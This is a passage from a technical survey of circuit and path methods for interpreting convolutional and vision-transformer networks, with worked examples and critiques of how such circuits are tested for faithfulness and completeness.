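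### Identifying an image without explaining the decision

A detector needs only units that behave differently for normal and altered images, whether or not those units cause the wrong answer. Several results suggest that a path has to meet few requirements to be useful for detection.

Qiu et al. and Gan et al. both found that, for almost every attack, tracing the path through only the last three layers of AlexNet detected the attack about as well as tracing it through the whole network. Those three layers are fully connected and come after all the convolutions, so a high detection score is almost no evidence of whether the earlier part of the path is right.

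How the units are chosen also matters less than one might expect. A faster version of the detector by Gan and colleagues selects the most strongly activated neurons and ignores their contribution to the answer, the shortcut cautioned against in the sheepdog and ball example. On AlexNet, it scored only 0.03 below Qiu and colleagues' method and 0.06 above Wang and colleagues' method.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, dispensed with contribution altogether. Their paths have one neuron per layer (in a convolutional layer, the average of one channel). For each class, the search works as follows:

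1. Choose a random neuron in every layer.
2. Record their activations for the class's training images and draw a boundary around the normal values.
3. Test the boundary on a mixture of normal and anomalous images. With the threshold set so that 95% of normal images pass, count the anomalies it catches.
4. Replace the neuron in one random layer, and keep the change if the new path catches more anomalies.
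5. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds.

Zhao and colleagues run the search several times and judge each new image by a vote among the resulting paths. They report that this outperforms earlier detectors and also works on random noise and on images from unrelated datasets. But no step checks whether the neurons on a path influence the network's answer, or even whether one affects the next, so the paths can identify unusual inputs without explaining what the network does.

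Detection can't confirm the paths of Wang and colleagues or Qiu and colleagues, though the paths may still be correct. An intervention would be more convincing. If the altered image's path explains the error, resetting its abnormal units to their activations on the original image should bring back the correct answer, and resetting the same number of other units should not.

### Paths in software testing

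Software engineers use paths differently, to measure coverage, which is how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised a program. One such measure is the share of statements or branches that the tests have run. An early equivalent for neural networks counted the neurons that at least one test image had activated. This was a poor guide because a few images can activate every neuron and still leave most of the network's behaviour untested.

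*NPC* (Neuron Path Coverage) measures coverage using the relevance-based paths described earlier instead of single neurons. It extracts a path for every training image, divides the paths of each predicted class into clusters, and merges each cluster into one "abstract" path. A class can therefore have several abstract paths, so the paths of very different images don't have to be merged. One version of the coverage measure compares the units on a new image's path with those on the nearest abstract path. The other is based on how strongly the image activates the units on the abstract path. A set of test images scores higher if it produces more varied paths or activations.

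This coverage differed between test sets of the same size that contained different numbers of natural errors. It was lower for test sets whose predictions were concentrated in a few classes. But coverage only measures the variety of paths, and the network may still classify an input correctly when it follows an unfamiliar path.

*Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) borrows another idea from programming, where a slice is the set of statements that affect a chosen result. Its tool, NNSlicer, works backwards from the output to compute the contributions of neurons and connections. It uses the resulting slices to detect adversarial images, prune networks, and choose which parts of a model to protect.

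Hashemifar and colleagues look for the source of a network's mistakes with formulas from ordinary debugging. One of these, called Tarantula, rates a unit by

$$\text{suspicion} = \frac{f}{f + p}$$

where $f$ is the share of wrong predictions in which the unit was active and $p$ is the same share for correct predictions. A unit that was active in 80% of the mistakes and 20% of the correct answers scores 0.8. After linking suspicious units into a pathway, Hashemifar and colleagues generate new images that activate it one layer at a time, and check whether the network makes mistakes on them.

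They report a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an earlier method that targets individual neurons. But when they used a simpler procedure to generate the images, the pathway method reached only 60.61%, well below DeepFault. Much of its success therefore seems to depend on how it generates images, not on the pathway alone. An image designed to activate certain units very strongly may also be misclassified for reasons unrelated to the network's original mistakes. A more direct test would be to switch off or repair the suspicious pathway and count how many of the original mistakes disappear and how many correct answers are lost.

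## Tracing kernels and connections between layers

Most of the paths described so far list channels without recording which channels feed which. If a path keeps 51 of the 512 channels in each of two neighbouring VGG-16 layers, 51 × 51 = 2,601 kernels join the kept channels. The list would be the same whether the computation relied on all of those kernels or on a few dozen.

Removing single kernels can isolate individual connections between channels. Suppose a channel that detects wheels feeds both a car detector and a clock-face detector in the next layer. Switching off the channel cuts both connections, while deleting one kernel cuts only one. A search over kernels can therefore keep the link from wheels to cars and drop the link from wheels to clocks. The result is a graph with channels as nodes and kernels as edges.

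### One filter as the target

A kernel diagram of a whole classifier could easily be too large to read. Hamblin and colleagues keep theirs small by targeting a single filter inside the network, because they expect it to need fewer kernels than a class prediction. In principle, the target can be any direction in a layer's activation space, but they only tested single filters.

They compared three ways of scoring a kernel, all borrowed from work on compressing networks. ActGrad applies the activation-times-gradient estimate to the kernel's own output map, before the filter adds that map to the others:

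$$S_{\text{ActGrad}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\left|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\right|$$

Here $f$ is the target filter's response, $a_{h,w}$ is the value of the kernel's map at one position, and $H$ and $W$ are the map's height and width. SNIP uses the kernel's weights $w_{i,j}$ instead of its activations:

$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \frac{1}{K_hK_w}\sum_{i,j}\left|w_{i,j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{i,j}}\right|$$

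$K_h$ and $K_w$ are the kernel's height and width. The two scores have more in common than the formulas suggest. Imagine multiplying the whole kernel by a number $c$ that normally equals 1. By the chain rule,

$$\sum_{h,w} a_{h,w}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \;=\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial c} \;=\; \sum_{i,j} w_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{i,j}}$$

Without the absolute values, the scores would differ only in what they divide by. ActGrad's absolute values keep positive and negative positions from cancelling, and SNIP's do the same for weights.

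Both scores estimate how much a kernel matters while the rest of the network is intact, although the search is about to remove most of it. FORCE tries to correct for this by applying SNIP in rounds, removing some kernels each time and rescoring the rest. To go from $m$ kernels to $k$ in $T$ rounds, it keeps $k_t$ kernels after round $t$, where

$$\log k_t = \frac{t}{T}\log k + \Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big)\log m$$

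Hamblin and colleagues pruned in ten rounds. With ten rounds, going from 10,000 kernels to 100 means keeping about 63% each time. However, each round tries to preserve the output of the already pruned network, so small errors can add up and move the circuit's output away from the original filter's.

All three scores depend on the image. Hamblin and colleagues add up each kernel's scores over a set of images, keep the highest-scoring share of kernels, and run the resulting subnetwork without retraining it.

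### Tests on four architectures

They tested the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, all trained on ImageNet. They also tested a second AlexNet, trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels and filters towards zero. This extra training lowered its top-1 accuracy from 56.55% to 53.03%. In each network they chose 60 random filters from the third convolutional layer onwards, so that every circuit would have some depth. They scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images, two per class, and kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels that can influence the target.

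The measure of success was the absolute Pearson correlation between the filter's original activations and the circuit's on the 2,000 images. ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in some cases, so the extra rounds of FORCE brought no clear benefit. All three beat a ranking by weight size, even in the AlexNet that the penalty had already made sparser.

The filters varied widely around the medians. Hamblin and colleagues extracted circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. When they kept half of each filter's kernels, every filter in the penalised network still had a correlation above 0.99 with the original. When they kept 20% or less, some filters deteriorated quickly, while others still correlated well with the original at 0.1%.

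Their most striking example is filter 56 in AlexNet's third layer, which they approximated with 13 of the 12,864 kernels that lead to it, few enough to show them all in a diagram. An image generated to excite the full filter suggests that it detects something complicated, but the diagram's thickest edges lead to a simple check for a magenta dot in the middle right of the filter's field of view.

This filter is far from typical. Thirteen kernels are about 0.1% of the total, and in the penalised AlexNet 81% of circuits that size had no unbroken route from the image to the target, compared with 6% of circuits that kept 1% of the kernels. Even connected circuits contained dead ends, which can be removed without changing the result. Biases also complicate the diagrams, because a filter that has lost all its kernels still outputs its bias. Hamblin and colleagues delete such filters entirely. This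 made a difference only when they kept less than 10% of the kernels, and even then the effect was usually small.

### What correlation leaves out

Suppose a filter's activations on four images are 0, 2, 4 and 10, and the circuit's are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. The correlation between them is 1, although the circuit's signal is ten times too weak. If a filter in the next layer has a bias of −5, the original signal of 10 activates it but the circuit's signal of 1 doesn't. Adding a constant to every activation doesn't change the correlation either. Hamblin and colleagues took the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that reversed the sign of every activation would also score 1.

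They justify the measure by noting that the original activations can be recovered from a perfectly correlated circuit. Correlation is a fair test of whether the circuit distinguishes images in the same way as the filter, but it doesn't show that the circuit could replace the filter in the network. It is also looser than their original objective, which sums the absolute differences in activation. A high correlation over 2,000 mixed images can also hide large errors on a rare kind of image. Because they chose and tested the kernels on the same images, the correlations may be somewhat inflated.

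### Separate circuits inside one filter

Some filters, called polysemantic, respond strongly to things that seem unrelated. Filter 9 in the fifth layer of the penalised AlexNet responds to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The two may have something in common that people don't notice, or the filter may combine two separate computations.

Hamblin and colleagues tested this by extracting one circuit from the terrier images alone and another from the metal images. If the filter detects a common pattern, the terrier circuit should still respond to metal. This time they measured the difference in activation rather than the correlation. As they removed more kernels, each circuit lost its response to the other category while its response to its own category was still close to the original. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels, which detect simple edges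 and spots, but diverged in later layers.

Any circuit should work best on the images used to extract it, so as a control the researchers mixed the terrier and metal images, split the mixture at random, and extracted a circuit from each half. These two circuits overlapped heavily, and each worked about as well on the other half as on its own. Another filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text, also split into two circuits.

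Separate circuits don't prove that a filter has separate meanings, though. Hamblin and colleagues also studied a fourth-layer filter that appears to detect concentric circles. A circuit they extracted from a single arc still responded to arcs of other sizes, but not to arcs at other rotations. A circuit for a different rotation shared few kernels with the first (Jaccard overlap below 0.1). Few people would say that this filter has several unrelated meanings, because it detects one shape by assembling parts that each have their own kernels.

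### Sorting images by the circuit they use

To find polysemantic filters, Hamblin and colleagues first grouped each filter's top images by the activations of the whole layer, then looked for a circuit for each group. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, instead use the circuits to define the groups. For each neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet, they take the 100 images that activate it most. For each image, they use activation times gradient to score how much each neuron in the layer below contributed. They then use k-means to sort these lists of scores into a chosen number of clusters, usually two, and the centre of each cluster defines a "virtual neuron". A new image belongs to the virtual neuron whose centre is closest to its own list of scores. This method split one ResNet-50 neuron into a virtual neuron for lipsticks and another for boars.

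To judge the groups, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the part that had activated the neuron, then compared the crops using CLIP, a separate model that places similar images close together. PURE produced tighter and better separated groups than clustering by the activations of the neuron's own layer. It did almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, another vision model. The advantage over activations makes sense because activations reflect everything in the image. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon. A boat or an aeroplane elsewhere in the picture changes the layer's activations but has little to do with why that neuron fired.

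CLIP is an imperfect test of whether a neuron has more than one meaning. One neuron appears to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs. The k-means algorithm also returns two clusters even when the neuron has one meaning or three. PURE traces a neuron back only one layer, so its "circuit" is a list of immediate inputs. Dreyer and colleagues didn't switch off a cluster's inputs to check that the response to one kind of image disappears while the response to the other remains.

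The virtual neurons exist only as groups of images, which limits what researchers can do with them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) builds real ones by adding a layer in which two new channels each receive the inputs relevant to one class, and a third subtracts whatever the two count twice. The network's output stays the same, but the method requires class labels. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does not require labels. It clusters the contributions much as PURE does, then divides the unit's incoming weights among several subunits so that the shares add up to the original weights.

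Suppose a unit has weights of 2, 3 and 1 on three inputs, where the first input is active for terriers, the second for metal and the third for both. The terrier subunit has weights of 2, 0 and 0.5, and the metal subunit has weights of 0, 3 and 0.5. On a terrier image with inputs of 1, 0 and 1, the subunits output 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to the original unit's output of 3.

Any division of the weights, even a random one, gives the correct sum, so preserving the output exactly is not evidence that the subunits are meaningful, though it is useful for editing a network. That evidence has to come from what the subunits respond to, and by this measure DUNE matches or beats the methods that Bağcı and colleagues compared it with.

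### Cross-layer attribution

All these methods start from one chosen unit. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from example images of a concept and look for groups of neurons that strongly influence each other from one layer to the next. Their cross-layer attribution between neuron $m$ and neuron $n$ in the following layer is

$$\text{attr}(m,n) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\;\; |a_m|\cdot\frac{\partial \lVert a_n\rVert_2}{\partial a_m}$$

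where $\lVert a_n\rVert_2$ is the overall size of $n$'s activation and the mean runs over the example images $x$. The search keeps a fixed number of neurons, $k$, in every layer:

1. Compute the attribution between every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers.
2. In the first layer, keep the $k$ neurons with the largest total attribution to the next layer.
3. Move forward, keeping the $k$ neurons in each layer that receive the most attribution from those already kept.
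4. Sweep backwards and then forwards, choosing each layer's neurons again to fit the neighbouring layer, until the selection stops changing.

The sweeps can correct a bad start. Take $k = 1$ and these attributions:

| | to $n_1$ | to $n_2$ | to $n_3$ | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from $m_1$ | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| from $m_2$ | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The search starts with $m_1$, which has the larger total, and moves forward to $n_2$. Moving back, it finds that $m_2$ influences $n_2$ more than $m_1$ does, so it selects $m_2$ and $n_2$. But if the top row were 5, 2 and 2, the search would move from $m_1$ to $n_1$, find that $m_1$ is the best source for $n_1$, and stop without finding the strongest connection in the table.

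Rajaram and colleagues first checked the method on InceptionV1's car detector, which earlier researchers had traced by hand from its largest weights. With 100 photographs of cars and $k = 5$, the method recovered the detector, its window, wheel and car-body inputs, and other neurons that respond to cars.

For a test with a known answer, they made a dataset called CatFish. Each image shows objects from two ImageNet classes side by side on a plain background, and each pair is its own class, such as "tabby-pajama". They fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 20 of these classes. Then they looked for the circuit of a single concept, such as tabby cats, and cut the connections between its neurons in two neighbouring layers. Everything outside the circuit kept its original activations.

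Removing the tabby circuit should reduce accuracy on every class that contains a tabby and not affect the others. Rajaram and colleagues found roughly this pattern for the concepts they tested. Accuracy fell on the classes containing the concept and rose slightly on the rest. Removing circuits made of the most active neurons had a much smaller effect, and removing those chosen at random or by weight size had almost none. When the network was shown a sports car with a loafer after the sports-car circuit was removed, it gave roughly equal probability to each class that contains a loafer, so the circuit had evidently carried information about the car and little else.

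This is stronger evidence than there is for most paths, but the test covers all the connections between two layers at once, so it reveals little about any one of them. CatFish images are also tidier than photographs, and Rajaram and colleagues trained the network on classes built from the concepts they then looked for.

A more practical test used CLIP, which can misread a picture with a misleading label written on it. Rajaram and colleagues traced a text-reading circuit from 50 images and removed it, cutting 6% of the connections in one layer. Accuracy on pictures of traffic lights overlaid with the name of the wrong colour rose from 3% to 87%. The main limitation, as they acknowledge, is that every layer has to contribute the same preset number of neurons, even if the concept needs more or fewer.

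### Concepts as directions

Channels may be the wrong nodes for a diagram if one channel can carry several concepts and one concept can spread over several channels. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead uses directions in each layer's activation space. The method takes 50 images of a class and divides each into regions where a layer's activations are similar, working down from the last layer. It then runs each region through the network with the rest of the image blank and clusters the resulting activations. Each cluster is a concept, and its centre $q$ is a node.

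To draw an edge, they train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's regions from random images. The direction $V$ that best separates them represents the concept. For each region $x$ of the later concept, they ask whether moving the earlier layer's activations along $V$ would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre $q_l$:

$$S(x) = -\nabla\,\big\lVert f_l(f_j(x)) - q_l\big\rVert_2 \cdot V$$

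Here $f_j(x)$ is the earlier layer's activations, and $f_l$ computes the later layer's activations from them. (Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but their description of a positive score requires it.) The weight of the edge is the share of regions with a positive $S(x)$. If 36 of 40 regions have a positive score, the weight is 0.9.

The weight therefore measures how consistent an influence is, regardless of its strength. A weight of 0.5 means no consistent influence, and one close to 0 means that the earlier concept consistently has a negative influence on the later one. Kowal and colleagues repeat the calculation with 20 sets of random images and discard any edge whose weight doesn't differ significantly from 0.5.

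For the class "tow truck" in VGG-16, the diagram shows wheels and asphalt combining into a wheel on a road. Diagrams for 50 classes had more concepts in early layers and only about two in the last layer, typically the object and its background. A diagram of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and a diagram of all layers takes 36 hours.

The evidence for the nodes is reasonable. When Kowal and colleagues subtracted the direction of a randomly chosen concept at each of four layers, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. The evidence for the edges is less direct. They averaged the weights along all routes from a concept to the class, and found that concepts with higher averages also had higher class logits when the network was given only their regions. But they summed the logits over a concept's regions without dividing by the number of regions, so common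 concepts could score higher just because they had more regions. They also didn't cut any edges to test their effect on the output.

Later work also links concepts instead of channels. *ConceptFlow* (2025) gives every pair of filters in neighbouring layers a matrix that describes how concepts in one filter turn into concepts in the other. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026) builds a graph of how concepts combine across layers into evidence for a class.

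### Granular Concept Circuits

Cross-layer attribution returns one circuit for a set of images, even if the images contain several concepts. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) finds many small circuits for a single image. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 in ResNet-50, including separate circuits for the sky, flags and a clock.

Each circuit grows forward from a root, which is a channel whose activation on the photograph ranks in the top 1% across the whole dataset. To decide which channels in the next layer to connect to it, Kwon and colleagues switch the source channel $c$ off and measure how far each target channel $i$ falls:

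$$S_{NS}(i) = \frac{\max\big(0,\; f_i(a) - f_i(\hat a_c)\big)}{\sum_j \max\big(0,\; f_j(a) - f_j(\hat a_c)\big)}$$

Here $a$ is the source layer's activations, $\hat a_c$ is the same activations with channel $c$ set to zero, and $f_i$ is the function that computes target $i$'s activation from them. If zeroing the channel lowers one target from 5 to 2, lowers another from 4 to 3 and raises a third from 2 to 2.5, their neuron sensitivity scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

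A channel can also affect others that have nothing to do with the concept it detects. The semantic flow score is meant to exclude these by comparing the images that activate each channel most:

$$S_{SF}(i) = \frac{|T_c \cap T_i|}{|T_c|}$$

$T_c$ is the set of top images for the source channel $c$, and $T_i$ is the set for the target channel $i$. If four of the source's ten top images are also among the target's, the score is 0.4.

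An edge has to pass a threshold on both scores. For sensitivity, Kwon and colleagues use peak-over-threshold, a statistical method that fits a curve to the largest scores to pick out the exceptionally high ones. They recommend a starting percentile of 90 to 95 because they found that lower percentiles add channels without making the circuits more important to the prediction. For semantic flow, the threshold is the average score in the target layer. Each target whose edge passes both thresholds joins the circuit and becomes a source in turn, and the search ends when no new edge qualifies.

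These scores can miss some connections and exaggerate others. Setting negative changes to zero removes every inhibitory edge, but AlexNet's circle detector responds negatively to square corners, which may help it tell them apart from circles. Dividing by the total can give a strong edge to a source with almost no influence, because falls of 0.003 and 0.001 produce the same scores, 0.75 and 0.25, as falls of 3 and 1. The semantic flow score favours channels that detect the same thing over channels that build something new. For example, a wheel detector's top images might be close-ups of wheels, few of which are among a car detector's top images.

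Residual networks probably strengthen this preference. The shortcut carries a copy of a source channel forward, and switching off the channel is likely to lower that copy more than anything else. The copy will also tend to respond most strongly to the same images. An edge between the channel and its copy shows that the block passed a signal on, but not that it computed anything from it.

### What the ablations show

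Kwon and colleagues switched off the neurons in the circuits for 100 ImageNet photographs and measured the average logit. For comparison, they switched off the same number of neurons chosen at random or from outside the circuits.

| Network | Nothing off | Random neurons off | Circuits off | Neurons outside the circuits off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.17 | 15.66 | 6.41 | 16.12 |
| ResNet-101 | 17.46 | 13.80 | 6.18 | 14.58 |
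| VGG-19 | 20.94 | 19.03 | 12.93 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 15.01 | 12.95 | 15.88 |

Switching off the circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.35 for random neurons and 1.6 for neurons outside the circuits (the paper reports 1.74, but its own four figures average 1.6). The difference between circuits and random neurons is clear in the two ResNets and VGG-19 but modest in MobileNetV3, where switching off the circuits lowered the logit by 4.4 and switching off random neurons lowered it by 2.3. In three vision transformers, switching off the circuits lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for random neurons.

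The circuits evidently contain neurons that the prediction needs. But random neurons are a lenient comparison, because many of them are barely active for the photograph, while every circuit starts from a channel in its top 1%. Equally active neurons from outside the circuits would have been a better control. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the circuits are both faithful and complete, but they never ran a circuit with everything else switched off, so they didn't test whether the circuits are sufficient. A class logit is also a coarse measure for testing whether one circuit represents flags and another the sky.

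Kwon and colleagues tested the edges separately in the last block of ResNet-50, removing or restoring them in order of sensitivity. The output changed as expected, but it changed slightly faster when they ranked the edges by cross-layer attribution, which is a gradient estimate. Attribution therefore ranked the edges at least as well as their own method, which switches off each source. They respond that their method also separates concepts, which attribution doesn't attempt. In a survey of 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate and 70% preferred the circuits to Visual Concept Connectomes. This supports the claim that the circuits are readable, but people can't tell from a picture whether one channel influences another.

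### What an edge means

These methods produce similar-looking diagrams, with small pictures joined by lines that are thicker or darker for stronger connections, but the lines stand for different things.

| Method | Node | Edge | Strength of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamblin and colleagues | channel | a kernel of the trained network | estimated effect on the target filter |
| Rajaram and colleagues | channel | influence between neighbouring layers | activation times gradient, averaged over images |
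| Kowal and colleagues | direction | influence between any two layers | share of image regions pushed towards the later concept |
| Kwon and colleagues | channel | influence on the next layer, plus shared top images | measured fall in activation, relative to other targets |

Only the kernel diagrams show connections that physically exist in the network. Someone can test a diagram by deleting every kernel that isn't drawn and checking whether what remains still matches the filter. Weight size alone can still be misleading, because a large kernel carries nothing when its source channel is dead. This is presumably why ranking by weight size did badly in both Hamblin's and Rajaram's tests.

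Measured or estimated effects avoid that problem but hold only for the images used to obtain them. Cross-layer attribution and Granular Concept Circuits also cover only effects on the next layer, so a channel in a Granular Concept Circuit may strongly affect one in the next layer without either affecting the class. The scores of Hamblin and colleagues measure each kernel's effect on the final target, however many layers lie between.

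The edges between directions are the hardest to interpret. They come partly from the network's gradients, which reflect real influence, and partly from a classifier trained on examples. If asphalt usually appears with wheels in those examples, the direction for "asphalt" may also contain some "wheel", and the weight of an edge from asphalt to a later concept could come from the wheels. Shared top images show a purely statistical association between two channels, which can exist without either channel feeding the other.

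A test can also switch edges on and off. For vision transformers, Žukowska et al. make a second version of each image with the object painted out. The edges in the circuit carry activations from the original image, while the other edges carry activations from the altered one. If the network still gives its original answer, the circuit's edges carried enough information about the object to produce it.

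## Measuring whether a subnetwork is faithful

A faithful subnetwork reproduces the full network's computation, not just its output. Comparing two computations in every detail is impractical, so each test compares something narrower, such as the predicted class. A subnetwork that passes one test can therefore fail a stricter one.

### From the top class to interventions

Suppose the top row shows a network's logits for a photograph of a deer, and the rows below show the logits of three subnetworks, P, Q and R, for the same photograph.

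| | Deer | Horse | Dog | Probability of "deer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full network | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.98 |
| P | 5 | 4.9 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Q | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0.98 |
| R | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.98 |

All three pass the most lenient measure, which is whether the top class is correct. That measure does not reflect that P barely distinguishes the deer from a horse.

Comparing probabilities exposes P. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

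$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the full network's probability for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the subnetwork's. It is about 0.56 for P and zero for Q, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax. Probabilities also hide large changes in the logits when a network is already very confident.

Comparing the subnetwork's logits with the full network's reveals Q's error. For small vision networks, Hadad and colleagues require the distance between the two sets of logits to stay below a fixed tolerance. Q's error does not change which class is chosen, though, and some researchers deliberately ignore errors of this kind. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) subtracts the average logit from the target logit, which gives 4 for both Q and the full network.

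R passes every test of its output, even if it computes its logits differently from the full network. Comparing the internal activations of the two can reveal such a difference. In the earlier four-unit network, keeping only $a_1$ and $b_2$ gave the right output for inputs of 1 and 1 but raised $b_2$ from 0 to 1, which a unit-by-unit comparison would detect.

Looser comparisons might miss a difference in overall scale between a subnetwork and the full network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model circuits with the full models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two networks represent the same pairs of inputs as similar. The median CKA was at least 0.93, but CKA ignores overall scale, as does the correlation that Hamblin and colleagues used.

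A subnetwork can also match the full network's activations but lack a backup unit. The subnetwork of $a_2$ and $b_1$ matches the full network's output, and both of its units have their original value of 1. But setting $a_2$ to zero in both networks leaves the full network's output at 1, because $b_2$ takes over, and reduces the subnetwork's output to 0. Only the strictest measure, which compares responses to interventions, detects this difference.

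One such intervention is to copy activations from one input into the run on another, then check whether the output follows the first input. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it to compare groups of inputs within individual language models, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the first input at least 94% of the time. Copying in the first three layers never had this effect, which shows that the test could fail. The same procedure could compare a convolutional network with its subnetwork, but it would cover only the interventions researchers tried.

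The results of all these measures depend on which images are used. If the test includes only images that the network classifies correctly, it can't show whether the subnetwork makes the same mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that circuits in language models can fail to reproduce many of the model's errors. On a task of completing a sentence with the right name, a circuit reproduced only 14.2% of the errors, and adding 63 missing pieces raised this to 75.1%. A test of a deer subnetwork should therefore include images of deer that the network mistakes for horses.

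### Normalised faithfulness and completeness

Recent papers often condense the comparison into one number:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(G) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the chosen output, such as the logit of the predicted class, $C$ is the circuit and $G$ is the full network. The empty circuit, $\emptyset$, is the network with every removable unit switched off or replaced. If $m$ is 10 for the full network, 2 for the empty circuit and 9 for the circuit, the score is $(9-2)/(10-2) = 0.875$. Dividing 9 by 10 would give 0.9, but the empty circuit would then score 0.2 instead of 0.

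The score exceeds 1 when the circuit's output is higher than the full network's. A circuit that gives 11 scores $(11-2)/(10-2) = 1.125$. This can happen when the removed units were evidence against the predicted class, such as horse detectors that lowered the "deer" logit. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* caps such scores at 1 because the aim is to match the original network. The cap treats an overshoot as a perfect match, so the uncapped score's distance from 1 in either direction would be a better measure.

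Averaging over images can hide the same problem. If the full network outputs 10 and the empty circuit outputs 2 on each of two photographs, a circuit that outputs 14 on one and 6 on the other has faithfulness scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The scores average to 1, which is the score for perfect faithfulness, even though the circuit's output is off by 4 on both photographs.

Completeness applies the same formula to what remains of the full network after removing the circuit, $f(G \setminus C)$. A low value is good because it means the rest of the network cannot perform the circuit's function. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

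In the first example with two deer-head channels, the probability of "deer" was 0.9997 with both on, 0.88 with one and 0.02 with neither. A circuit containing only channel A has a faithfulness of 0.88. Its completeness is also 0.88, because channel B remains when A is removed. The high completeness value indicates that B is a backup, which the faithfulness score alone does not show.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports both measures for circuits made of "features". These are patterns of activation that a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from each layer. The table gives the results for one vision transformer on 1,500 ImageNet images. Completeness is subtracted from 100% so that higher is always better.

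| Circuit | Faithfulness | 100% − completeness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| random features | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| cross-layer attribution | 56.3% | 92.5% | 57.2% |
| residual replacement model | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

Each figure summarises circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, so 94.1% is not the score of any particular circuit. Random circuits score 78.1%, probably just because removing enough of a network breaks it, so a fairly high score doesn't by itself show that a circuit is faithful.

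### Whether the kept units affect one another

The table's last column checks the connections inside the circuit. The causality measure switches off the circuit's nodes in one layer and records how far the activations of its nodes in a later layer fall:

$$\text{causality} = \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{d \in V} \frac{\Delta d}{d}$$

$V$ is the set of the circuit's nodes in the later layer, $d$ is a node's original activation and $\Delta d$ is how much that activation falls. If one node's activation falls from 5 to 2 and another's from 4 to 3, the falls are 60% and 25%, and the score is their mean, 42.5%. The paper averages this score over all the layers.

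Cross-layer attribution had slightly higher causality than the residual replacement model but much lower faithfulness, which fits a search that considers only effects on the next layer. (The paper had to write its own version of the method because there was no public code.)

The measure needs non-negative activations, so it suits channels after a ReLU, as long as it skips dead channels. In a ResNet it would probably give scores that are too high, because it would count the fall in the shortcut's copy of a channel even if no filter had used that channel.

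### What replaces a removed activation

All these scores require a value to replace the outputs of the removed units. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers learned their weights and biases with those outputs present. Suppose a filter multiplies each of two channels by 0.5 and adds a bias of −3. If both channels equal 4, the sum is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the filter is active. Setting one channel to zero lowers the sum to −1 and turns the filter off, even if that channel equals 4 on every photograph and so carries no information about any particular one. In that case, replacing the channel with its mean would leave the sum at 1.

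Normalisation passes the shift caused by zeroing channels on to later layers. ResNets usually follow a convolution with batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both stored during training. If these are 6 and 2, a typical input of 6 becomes 0. If zeroing channels lowers the input to 2, the output becomes −2, a value the next layer may rarely have received during training. Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which recalculates the mean and standard deviation for each input, so removing one unit rescales all the others.

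*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, gives a way to calculate how far a replacement moves a unit. It compares two inputs that differ in the property of interest. If the unit's activation is $a_1$ on the input being tested and $a_2$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then replacing the activation with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a_1 - a_2}$$

On this measure, slightly rearranged from the paper's version, leaving a unit's activation unchanged gives 1, replacing it with the partner input's activation gives −1, and a neutral value gives 0. If the unit's activation is 6 on the original input and 4 on the partner, setting it to zero gives −5, far beyond the partner's −1. Zeroing this unit therefore does much more than remove the information that distinguishes the two inputs.

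Setting a channel to zero is reasonable when the channel would be zero without the feature it detects. Suppose a deer-head channel is 6 on a photograph of a deer and 0 when the deer is absent. With the channel set to zero, the same formula gives −1, exactly as it would without the deer. Many channels late in a convolutional network behave roughly like this after their ReLU.

If a channel is usually zero, its mean can be a less typical value than zero. A channel that is 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. This may help explain why *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that fixing a unit at its mean damaged the networks more than fixing it at zero.

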